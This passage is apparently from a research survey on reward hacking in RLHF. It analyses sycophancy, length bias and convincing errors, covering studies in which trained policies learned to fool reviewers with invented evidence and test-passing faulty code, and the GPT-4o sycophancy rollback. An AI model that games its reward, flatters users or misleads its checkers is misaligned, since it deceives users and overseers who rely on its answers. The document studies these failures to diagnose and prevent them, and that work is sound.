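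The other four features have a milder version of this problem. The team recruited people in the United States and Britain through Prolific and required a written justification for each choice. The reward models' training data came from several older datasets with their own raters and instructions. Having to justify a choice probably makes people more careful, so the new raters' preferences may lie between H and V.

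The correlations in the previous section, slightly negative for people and positive for trained models, both come from these counterfactual pairs. Their sizes aren't directly comparable, because raters' inconsistency pulls their correlation towards zero, while a reward model gives the same answer every time. The difference in sign is harder to explain by inconsistency.

### Searching the preference data

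The team also examined 2,500 of the answer pairs the reward models had trained on. Raters had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it.

In the training data, technical answers won slightly more often than they lost. But in the counterfactual pairs that produced the 20.9% figure, where jargon was the only difference, people mostly rejected it. Confounded data could explain both results, since answers with technical vocabulary may also have been better informed. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two groups of raters also differed.

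A developer can combine the results of the training data search with the raters' judgments of the counterfactual pairs. If the feature often won in the training data and raters also like it in isolation, the reward model probably learned a real preference. If it often won but raters are indifferent to it in isolation, the likely cause is confounding. If it rarely appeared, or won only half the time, the labels don't obviously explain the bonus, and the developer should examine what the reward model had learned before it was trained on any labels.

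### Changing the base model

Developers build a reward model from a base model, a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the reward model keeps some of the base model's leanings. They had reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to the question of what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love". One built on Meta's Llama preferred "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

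The researchers then trained their own reward models from small Gemma and Llama models with identical data and settings. They tracked the ranks of words about achievement, such as "success", and words about relationships, such as "friends". On about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models narrowed early, stabilized about a third of the way through training and never closed. With another dataset, removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from the others after that much data.

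One can therefore also test an exploit by retraining the reward model from a different base model on the same preference data and measuring the bonus again. If the bonus disappears, the preference data alone did not produce it, and the base model probably contributed. Any preference that comes from the base model and that the raters don't share is reward model error. However, the evidence that reward models inherit preferences from their base models comes mainly from one-word answers to questions about values, and it's uncertain how much of an exploit in long answers would come from the base model.

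A bonus that survives the change suggests that the fault lies in the data. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, for example, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on Reddit comments, treating the comment with more upvotes as preferred. They then had the models compare two copies of the same comment, one with "I am a woman." added at the front. A reward model built on Llama 2 and trained on legal advice chose the copy with the added sentence 98.8% of the time.

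Although a tiny but consistent bonus could have produced that ranking, the actual bonus was large enough to overturn many real differences in quality. Adding the sentence to the worse of two different comments reduced the reward model's accuracy by 18 percentage points. Kumar and colleagues tried seven base models, each with its own pattern of preferences among such sentences. After training on the Reddit data, the models shared much the same pattern and consistently ranked "I am a woman." above "I am a man." The researchers conclude that the bias comes largely from the datasets.

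Their conclusion rules out the base model as the main source, but it doesn't establish that Reddit's readers favour women's legal advice. Comments that mention the writer's own situation might be more helpful. To find out, someone would have to show readers the two copies, which Kumar and colleagues did not do. Agreement between base models is also weaker evidence if they were trained on much the same text.

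### Replacing the judges with models

Human judgements are the expensive part of the test, so researchers often use a language model instead. Wang and colleagues automate the whole search. A language model reads sampled answers with their scores and proposes features that might explain them. Other models write the counterfactual pairs, the reward model scores them, and a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the better version. The program keeps the features that raise the reward most and that the judge chooses least often, generates variations on them, and repeats. A feature counts as a bias if the reward model gives it a positive bonus and the judge chooses it less than half the time.

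Of the 17 candidates in the team's final test on new prompts, 10 clearly met both conditions. The oddest was putting three spaces between words. In answers to questions about politics, this gained 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on the rewriter, but the judge chose the triple-spaced version in only 2% of pairs. In workplace emails, it lost 3.7 points. In a follow-up on questions about events that never happened, adding specific false details gained 2.5 points, and the judge chose those answers 16% of the time.

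The method finds a gap between the reward model and a capable judge, which is r − V if the judge is sound. It doesn't show how much of that gap comes from the raters' own judgments and how much from the reward model's failure to match them, because nobody asked ordinary raters. For triple spaces, the reward model is probably at fault, since it's hard to imagine raters who like them. But a hurried rater who doesn't look anything up may well prefer an answer with invented details because it is more specific, and then the reward model would be copying the raters faithfully. Raters working under cautious safety instructions might also have approved of another confirmed bias, advising people upset by a conspiracy theory to see a mental health professional.

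The definition also misses cases where the judge slightly favours a feature and the reward model strongly favours it, because the judge's share stays above half and the program discards the candidate. Keeping the predicted probabilities and comparing them with the judge's share would catch these cases.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons a bad answer can get a high score when a language model checks each answer against a rubric during training. The checker may have misapplied the rubric, or the rubric may have had the wrong criteria. The first resembles an error in the reward model, and the second resembles a flaw in the raters' preferences.

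To isolate the checker's faults, the team kept the prompts, answers and rubric the same and had three stronger models also apply the rubric. For criteria on which the policy had just begun to receive credit, they measured the share of that credit that all three stronger models rejected. Over training on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with a weak checker but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. The weak checker's mistakes were mostly simple, such as giving full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement.

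To isolate the rubric's faults, they had the three stronger models compare a policy trained with the strong checker to the original model, with and without the rubric. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, which leaves little to discourage padding and false statements.

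The design separates the checker from the rubric, because each comparison changes only one of them. The second comparison is especially persuasive, since the same judges reversed their verdict when the rubric was taken away. But it doesn't show which part of the rubric is at fault. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a fault in how criteria are added up, where meeting easy criteria makes up for missing a critical one. Suppose a critical criterion is worth three points and five easy ones are worth one each. An answer that misses the critical criterion but meets all the easy ones gets 5 out of 8, while an answer that meets the critical one and a single easy one gets 4. The worse answer can score higher even when every criterion is sensible and every check is correct.

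Mahmoud and colleagues also rely on models for every verdict. They compared their stronger judges with human experts on individual criteria and found that the judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, but they acknowledge that the judges may share failings with the checkers. The study uses judgements made without a rubric as its substitute for considered judgement, and these depend on the judges' preferences.

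### Where the test can mislead

A language model used as the better-informed judge may share the reward model's failings. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also had three commercial language models judge the pairs, and they chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who used one of them as the judge might conclude that a flattering exploit was not a fault and delete it from the catalogue. Using several models helps only if they don't all share the same bias. A sounder precaution is to have qualified people judge a sample of pairs for each feature and check the model's verdicts against theirs.

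Human raters can judge a feature differently when it's the only difference between two answers. The same team found that people's preference for structure was considerably stronger on the counterfactual pairs than in the training data, and their preference for jargon was weaker. They suggest that isolating a feature makes it more noticeable. A rater comparing two otherwise identical answers sees a needless apology at once, whereas the original raters, comparing answers that differed in many ways, may have been swayed by it without noticing. An investigator would then conclude that raters dislike apologies and blame the reward model for a preference it had learned from the original raters.

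Random insertion would make raters less likely to notice the feature being tested. The developer takes ordinary pairs of different answers, adds the feature to one answer in each pair at random, and mixes these pairs into a normal labelling job. Because the feature is assigned at random, it is the cause if raters choose the answers with it more often than chance would explain. The other differences between the answers add noise, so this method needs more judgements than counterfactual pairs do. Comparing the results of the two methods would show how much noticing the feature affects raters' choices.

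Nearly every step is harder with heavily overoptimized text. The preference data contains nothing like "28yo dude stubbornly postponees", so a search finds no examples, and the original raters never judged such text. Current raters can still judge it, and if they reject it, the fault lies with the reward model. But the pairs may be hard to write, because a rewriter that corrects spelling unasked will remove the oddities around the feature, and the bonus may depend on those oddities. In such cases, it is safer to edit the policy's answers by hand, changing only the suspected feature.

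A developer can also check the test on a fault whose location is known. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a model judge to study how a policy comes to exploit them. The same idea works for preference data. If a developer makes simulated raters favour a harmless phrase and trains a reward model on their choices, the test should report a rater flaw. If the raters ignore the phrase, but it appears mostly in answers they choose for other reasons, the test should report confounded data.

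## Where does the fault lie in flattery, long answers and convincing errors?

Flattery, long answers and convincing errors are among the most studied exploits, and for all three there is evidence about both raters and reward models. Most of the experiments measured only part of what the test requires, so deciding where the fault lies means combining results from several of them.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user, or praise them, when the facts don't justify it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origin in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and the team fitted a regression to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these comparisons.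 The regression got 71.3% of held-out choices right, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply won. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, or roughly 0.24 points of reward, and the crowdworkers also favoured truthful replies.

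A second experiment tested cases where agreement conflicted with truth. The team collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to each, one that agreed persuasively and one that corrected the mistake and explained why. The crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less often on harder misconceptions. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 gave the agreeing reply a higher score on 45% of the hardest ones. The agreeing replies were unusually persuasive because the team had used another reward model to select each from 4,096 attempts. The result shows that raters with no stake in a claim can prefer flattery, but not how often they do so in ordinary preference data.

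Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong, and a count of agreeable replies doesn't show how often that happens. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to grade each reply from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). On 299 test examples, the model's verdicts on unwarranted agreement matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

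They applied this grader to 41,783 instances from three datasets. Each margin below is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowdworkers playing the part of the user | Visitors to a public website that compares models | Annotators in five countries, choosing among four replies |
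| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreeable replies is weak. The two replies were equally agreeable in 40% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, 52% in Chatbot Arena and 70% in Community Alignment. Excluding these ties, people preferred the more agreeable reply 59%, 59% and 52% of the time, respectively.

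Part of the preference for agreement is also legitimate, since raters often rewarded agreement with people who were right. But it can still lead to an exploit when the data confound agreement with correctness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users in the preference data make valid claims, a reward model can learn to reward agreement even with users who are wrong.

The last row of the table shows why flattery has no single verdict. Suppose a reward model favours replies that endorse a user's bad treatment of a friend. If it learned from Chatbot Arena, it is probably copying its raters, who preferred the more validating reply by a wide margin. If it learned from Community Alignment, the same bonus would be reward model error, because those raters showed no such preference. (They may not have disliked validation either. The table includes groups with little more than 100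 comparisons, and at that size the margin of error is over ten points.)

Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the contrast partly to the task raters had in each dataset. Visitors to Chatbot Arena may pick the answer they like, while the Community Alignment task may encourage annotators to think about values. Chatbot Arena visitors also vote on answers to their own questions, so someone who asks whether they were right to shout at a colleague also judges the replies. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and models, so the comparison can't isolate the raters' role. A cleaner experiment would show the same pairs of answers to the person who wrote the prompt and to a stranger.

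Higher stakes also had no consistent effect. The margin was larger for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena (16.3 points versus 7.8) but smaller in HH-RLHF (2.9 versus 12.5). None of these figures come from counterfactual pairs, so agreeable replies may have won partly because they were warmer or better written.

### Instructions that ask for agreement

With model raters, researchers can change the instructions and keep everything else the same. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 attractive values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They also made a rubric favouring the opposite of each value, then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model separately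 on each of the 40 rubrics.

After 1,000 steps, the models trained for the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for those trained for the opposites and 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral judge. The gap between the values and their opposites grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250, 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at the end. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 values.

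The effect is small, and the team had searched 3,602 values for ones likely to produce it. Twenty values chosen at random had effects in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that well-meant instructions can cause sycophancy, but not how often they do. When they do, the fault is a rater flaw, because the judge applies a standard that its designers would reject on reflection.

### How a small preference grows

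In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when a slight preference, such as one that wins 55% of comparisons, makes a policy more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user believes something false and divide the answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one affect which group the reward model scores higher.

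For each such pair, let p be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. The paper measures rater bias by averaging log(p / (1 − p)) over pairs of answers that the reference policy might write. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters and the reward model has learned their preferences perfectly, this measure equals the average score of the agreeing answers minus that of the other answers. The reward model then favours agreement exactly when the measure is positive.

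This condition is different from agreement winning most of the votes. Suppose raters compare one correcting answer with each of ten agreeing answers. For nine of these, 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, but the tenth is so crude that only 1% prefer it. Agreement wins 54% of the votes, yet its average log-odds are about −0.1, because the 1% result lowers the average more than the nine 60% results raise it.

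Optimization then acts on this difference. Applied to the two groups of answers, the best possible policy's e^(s/β) weighting gives

odds after training = odds before × (average of e^(s/β) over agreeing answers) / (average of e^(s/β) over correcting answers)

where both averages use the reference policy's probabilities. Suppose 55% of raters prefer agreement in every pair, so that every agreeing answer leads by 0.2 points. With β at 0.1, the odds of agreement multiply by about 7.4. A reference policy that agreed with false claims 20% of the time would then do so 65% of the time. With β at 0.05, the figure is 93%.

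The shift also depends on how sure the reference policy was. If it agreed 0.1% of the time, the same multiplication would raise the rate to only 0.7%. The shift is therefore largest on questions where the reference policy is undecided.

Harder optimization can even reverse the direction of the change. Imagine that 99% of agreeing answers score one point below the corrections, while the other 1% are charming enough to score three points above. With β at 1, training cuts the odds of agreement by almost half. With β at 0.5, it multiplies them by about four, because the exponential gives the rare high scorers so much weight. A mild training run could therefore seem to fix sycophancy, while a harder run against the same reward model made it worse.

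Shapira and colleagues took many factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and for each generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Drawing more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.

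They suggest that sycophancy comes from people's preferences rather than from a failure of reward modelling. Their proofs can't establish this because they assume a reward model with unlimited data and capacity, which rules out most reward model error in advance. Their experiments can't establish it either, because no raters compared the answers.

Other measurements suggest that the fault lies in the reward model, at least on factual questions. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models on questions that each could answer correctly when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored that answer 24% to 63% of the time. Three of the models shared a training pipeline but had different base models, and their rates were 24%, 31% and 43%, so they can't all be accurate copies of the same raters. The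 model with the 43% rate had 0.6 billion parameters, and the one with the 24% rate had 8 billion and came from the same family. A larger model should copy a rater flaw more faithfully, so this difference looks more like an error that the larger model partly avoided, although this is only one pair of models.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also changed how it used memory and newer data. The company believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

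The updated model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it before the release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. It changed the model's system prompt on Sunday 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

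The trial with users relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it measured much the same thing as the new training signal. A flaw in users' reactions would have raised both the training reward and the trial results. Ziegler and colleagues had warned against evaluating a policy with the raters who trained it, and the trial was a large-scale version of that mistake. The expert testers came closest to considered judgement, but OpenAI gave their unease less weight than the favourable numbers.

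In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This is plausibly a rater flaw, because a reply can please someone in the moment even if they would reject it later. But OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and because it had changed several things at once, its account doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings alone contributed to the sycophancy.

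Flattery therefore exploits both reward model error and rater flaws, in proportions that depend on the claim and the rater. When a user is wrong about a checkable fact, much of the bonus for agreement appears to be reward model error. The evidence for a rater flaw is much better when users judge replies about their own conduct or rate an answer the moment they read it. A catalogue should list these cases as separate exploits.

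### Long answers

Reward models' tendency to score long answers higher was one of the first exploits that researchers measured carefully. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets: answers to general questions, compared by people; technical answers, ranked by upvotes; and conversations with automatically generated preferences. They then measured how closely score tracked length across eight answers to the same prompt.

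| | General questions | Technical questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the reward gained in training that remained at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning raised the reward on all three datasets. On the general questions, almost all of the gain came from longer answers, since answers of similar length scored nearly the same before and after training.

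It is tempting to compare the first row with the third and conclude that the reward models exaggerated a slight preference. But raters' inconsistency hides part of any preference they have. The reward model's accuracy helps to correct for this, because the same inconsistency limits it. If lengths, scores and rating noise are roughly normally distributed, the correlation between length and the raters' underlying preference can be at most

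sin(π × (0.557 − 0.5)) / sin(π × (0.615 − 0.5)) ≈ 0.50

for the general questions. The same calculation gives about 0.5 for the other two datasets. The reward models' correlations of 0.72 and 0.67 are well above that limit, while the 0.55 for technical questions is close to it. This is only a rough estimate, partly because the reward models' correlations come from newly generated answers instead of the answers in the data. It suggests that the reward models exaggerated a preference for longer answers that was already present in the labels.

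The way these reward models learned supports this reading. Singhal and colleagues found that the models' confidence stayed near zero for most training pairs. The pairs on which the models were confident mostly followed the rule that longer is better. When the models were confidently wrong, the raters had usually chosen the shorter answer.

### Do people want length or information?

Longer answers often contain more information, so raters who choose them may be choosing the information rather than the length. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the better of two outputs was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so annotators' preference for the better output doesn't show whether they cared about length. The team later had some annotators judge pairs again after reversing which output was longer, but warns that even this doesn't isolate length, because a longer version may contain more useful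 analysis and rewriting an output may change its quality.

There is some evidence that reward models' preference for length partly reflects what people want. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier research in which two methods of reducing a reward model's reliance on length more than doubled its failures on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. Someone who asks for a full explanation of a contract clause has good reason to reject a one-line reply.

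A result from Singhal and colleagues also suggests that length and information tend to increase together. They replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On general questions, language models acting as judges preferred the resulting policy to the original in 56% of comparisons, close to the 58% for ordinary training. The judges were not just favoring longer answers, because when the team drew eight answers from the original model and kept the longest, the judges preferred it only 48% of the time, although those answers were longer on average (141 tokens against 118). The researchers suggest that the KL penalty kept the trained policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to lengthen them by being more descriptive.

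Evidence against a real preference for length comes from pairs in which the longer answer adds words but no information. In the counterfactual pairs of *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, majorities of human raters chose the longer version only about a third of the time. Model raters seem more inclined to favour padding. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave three judge models one set of pairs in which the longer answer was mostly filler and another in which it was more complete. The models tended to favour the filler even though they could recognize added information, choosing the complete answer over the cut-down one in 88% to 100% of cases.

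Model raters also favour length in ordinary comparisons. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judge models picked the longer summary in about 74% of the pairs they decided, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest tendency for the answer humans preferred to be longer. If this difference holds more generally, a developer who replaces human raters with models would introduce a stronger length preference into the preference data, and a reward model could then copy it faithfully.

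Recent reward models can be biased for or against long answers. Fein and colleagues took school mathematics problems and generated a wrong answer, a correct answer of about 170 words and a padded correct answer of about 480 words for each. An older reward model, built on the base model DeBERTa, chose the ordinary correct answer over the wrong one no more often than chance, but it often chose the padded correct answer over the wrong one, evidently because it was longer. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored the padded correct answer below a short wrong one. Raters may well dislike 300 unnecessary words, but few would prefer a wrong answer to a padded correct one, so this is a new error in the reward models.

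*PIKA* (2025) also found a mild preference for length in a reward model. The model chose the longest of five answers for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance, and its scores correlated with length at 0.31.

Most of the evidence therefore suggests that a preference for longer answers is only sometimes a fault. There is no fault when the extra words carry information that people want. If a reward model scores answers higher for length itself, the most likely cause is confounded data, because longer answers usually contain more information in the pairs that raters see. Raters may also be at fault if they can't check the content and take length as a sign of care. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical questions, found that the preferred answers were systematically longer, but that preference was negatively associated with the qualities that matter for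 safety. A counterfactual test that compares doctors with other raters would show whether expertise removes the preference for length.

### Convincing errors

A convincing error is a wrong answer that persuades the people checking it. Wen and colleagues measured how reinforcement learning changed people's ability to catch such errors. In one task, a policy answered two-choice questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for each answer. Reviewers, mostly self-described teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes with each passage. In the other task, students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

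The researchers then looked at questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. The table gives the percentage of these wrong answers that the reviewers accepted as correct.

| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
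| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The reviewers' overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the policies' correctness hardly improved. Carelessness doesn't explain the change, because the reviewers earned more for correct verdicts, used their full three minutes on the passages before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs.

Training changed the answers themselves. Before training, the policy often invented irrelevant evidence or started out defending one option and ended up defending the other, which revealed that it was wrong. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics sounded plausible. Its faulty programs were harder to read but passed all three to five tests that a reviewer typically wrote, whereas the original policy's usually failed the first.

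Convincing errors are the clearest rater flaw of the three exploits because considered judgement has a definite answer. People with unlimited time had established the correct choice for each passage, and an average of 34 tests checked each program. The reviewers were also trying to find that answer. Someone who rewards flattery could insist that they really do value reassurance over correction, but a reviewer who accepts a broken program while trying to identify working ones can't say that they prefer it broken. Showing the reviewer the failed test should change the verdict.

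The experiment gives less clear evidence of how the policies learned to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and argue that major bugs made the training set-up unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. In the passage task, the reward models scored each argument without seeing the passage, so they could reward plausibility but not truth. The policy usually saw too little of the passage to work out the right answer, so it could improve little except its persuasiveness. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model in one of the three experiments, training made the policy considerably more accurate. The original team replied that they withheld the passage deliberately, to imitate people with no time to check a long text.

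This criticism matters more for the reward model than for the reviewers. It gives good reason to doubt that ordinary training would produce such large effects. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with people, and the original measurements show reviewers accepting between 30% and 47% of wrong answers even before reinforcement learning. In the passage task, two separate faults seem to have had the same effect, since the reward models couldn't see the evidence and the reviewers didn't have time to read it. The programming task comes closer to copying a flaw in the raters, because the researchers designed its reward to imitate how people check code.

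Fein and colleagues later found a related weakness in reward models. They added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to some answers and left others direct. All five reward models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when only the correct answer was hedged. Nobody asked raters to compare these answers, so it is unclear whether the models learned this preference from a human bias toward confidence or from confounded data, in which knowledgeable answers also tend to sound sure.

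Convincing errors are also the exploit a catalogue is most likely to miss. A developer who reads the trained policy's outputs will notice needless apologies and padding, but can be fooled by the same invented statistic that fooled a reviewer. Wen and colleagues make this point about spot checks. To find these errors, the developer needs prompts with known answers and can then look for cases where the reward rises but correctness does not.

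## Which exploits matter most, and which would a real training run reach?

The share of an overoptimized policy's answers that show each exploit is a poor way to rank exploits by how likely an ordinary training run is to produce them. Hard training pushes almost every feature with a clear reward bonus towards 100% of answers, so behaviours that were common before training and behaviours that were very rare end up with similar shares.

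In an invented example with two exploits, unneeded headings appear in 5% of the reference policy's answers and earn a bonus of 0.4 points, while a sign-off in Latin appears in one answer in 100,000 and earns 1.5 points. In the hard run, with β at 0.05, the best possible policy puts headings in 99.4% of its answers and the Latin sign-off in practically all of them. In the ordinary run, with β at 0.2, it puts headings in 28% of answers and the sign-off in 1.8%, so headings are about 16 times as common.

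### From base rate to prevalence

These figures come from the best possible policy's e^(s/β) weighting. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this rule to statistical physics and control theory, and notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

Split the possible answers to a prompt into those with the feature, which have a total probability of p under the reference policy, and those without it, which have 1 − p. Suppose that the feature adds the same b points to every answer and that the two groups would otherwise have the same spread of scores. Everything except the bonus then cancels. Training multiplies the first group's weight by an extra e^(b/β), and after rescaling its share is

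prevalence = p·e^(b/β) / (1 − p + p·e^(b/β))

This is a special case of the odds formula that Shapira and colleagues used for sycophancy. It depends only on the base rate p, the reward bonus b and the planned β, so a developer can calculate it for a catalogue entry before starting a run.

| Base rate | b/β = 3 | b/β = 5 | b/β = 7 | b/β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 94% | 99% | 99.96% |
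| 1% | 17% | 60% | 92% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 13% | 52% | 96% |
| One in a million | 0.002% | 0.015% | 0.11% | 2.2% |

A feature that starts in one answer in a thousand stays rare when b/β is 3 but appears in about half the answers when it is 7. The increase to half adds about 2.9 nats of KL divergence (nats are the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If several features are independent, their KL divergences add, so a run that ends at 9 nats could include about three increases of this size.

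Small preferences are enough to cause this. If the reward model has perfectly learned a 60% preference for a feature, the feature adds about 0.41 points of reward. With β at 0.05, its odds grow by a factor of 1.5 to the power of 20, or about 3,300, which raises its frequency from 0.1% of answers to 77%. A developer with fewer than about 400 judgements could easily miss such a preference in the data.

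Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that a rare behaviour overtakes a common one once its reward advantage, divided by β, offsets its rarity. Behaviour can therefore seem to change suddenly as β falls. Rearranging the formula gives the β at which an exploit reaches half of all answers:

β = b / ln((1 − p)/p)

The needless apology earns a bonus of 0.9 points and has a base rate of 2%, so it would appear in half of answers at a KL penalty coefficient of about 0.23. A team should expect the apology in about 11% of answers if it trains with a coefficient of 0.5, and in more than 99% if it trains with 0.1.

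Assuming a uniform bonus usually makes the estimate too low. If the bonus varies between answers to the same prompt, the policy can shift towards the wordings that earn the most. If the bonus is normally distributed with mean b and standard deviation σ, e^(b/β) becomes e^(b/β + σ²/(2β²)). With b = 0.4, σ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, a feature that starts at 0.1% reaches 29% instead of 5%. Variation between prompts has a different effect because the policy doesn't choose its prompts. A developer can account for it by making a separate estimate for each kind of prompt.

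### Will the run ever produce the feature?

The formula describes the best possible policy, but a real policy learns only from answers it writes during training. Each run by Baldo and colleagues had 200 steps of 512 answers, or 102,400 answers in all. In such a run, a feature with a base rate of 0.1% appears about once every two steps, so training has roughly a hundred chances to reinforce it even if it never becomes more common. A feature with a base rate of one in a million has an expected 0.1 appearances in the whole run and a 90% chance of never appearing. If it earned a full point with β at 0.05, the formula would put it in 99.8% of answers, yet the policy would probably finish training without ever writing it.

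How fast an exploit spreads also depends on how the algorithm assigns credit. Baldo and colleagues drew 16 answers to each prompt and compared each answer's reward with the group's average. If only one answer has the feature, the feature lifts it above the average by fifteen sixteenths of the bonus, but if all 16 have it, none gains an advantage. An exploit therefore gets little reinforcement when it is very rare or nearly universal, and spreads fastest in between.

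Measuring a small base rate takes many samples. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of strings that trick model judges into accepting wrong answers, samples 16 answers to each of 250 problems, or 4,000 in total, to estimate how often a starting policy writes each string. If a feature never appears in 4,000 answers, its base rate could still be as high as about 0.075%, by the usual 95% limit. At a b/β of 7, its prevalence could then be anywhere from zero to 45%. The study also plants 14 families of strings in its starting policies at rates of 0.3%, 1.2% and 4%, rotating the rates so that every family is planted at each one. This separates the effect of the base rate from the effect of how easily the strings fool the judge. The judge's error rate for a particular string can differ from the average for the string's family by as much as 67 percentage points, so a developer should measure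 the bonus on the wording that the policy uses.

Base rates also change during training. Suppose an exploit combines two independent features, each with a base rate of 0.1%, so the pair has a base rate of one in a million. If the first feature earns a bonus by itself and spreads to half the answers, the pair will appear about once every four training steps. If neither feature earns anything without the other, the run will probably never find the pair. Li and Liu describe this second case as a barrier, where reaching a behaviour requires a series of improbable intermediate steps. A developer estimating reach should therefore ask whether part of the exploit earns reward by itself.

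Some training recipes periodically replace the reference policy with the current one, which resets the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of training, each penalized against the previous round's result, have the same theoretical optimum as one round with β divided by k. A team that resets once while training at β = 0.1 should therefore use β = 0.05 in the estimate. In that paper's experiments, the equivalence held for the reward model's score, but resetting produced a considerably higher true reward than lowering β, so true reward also depends on how training reaches the optimum.

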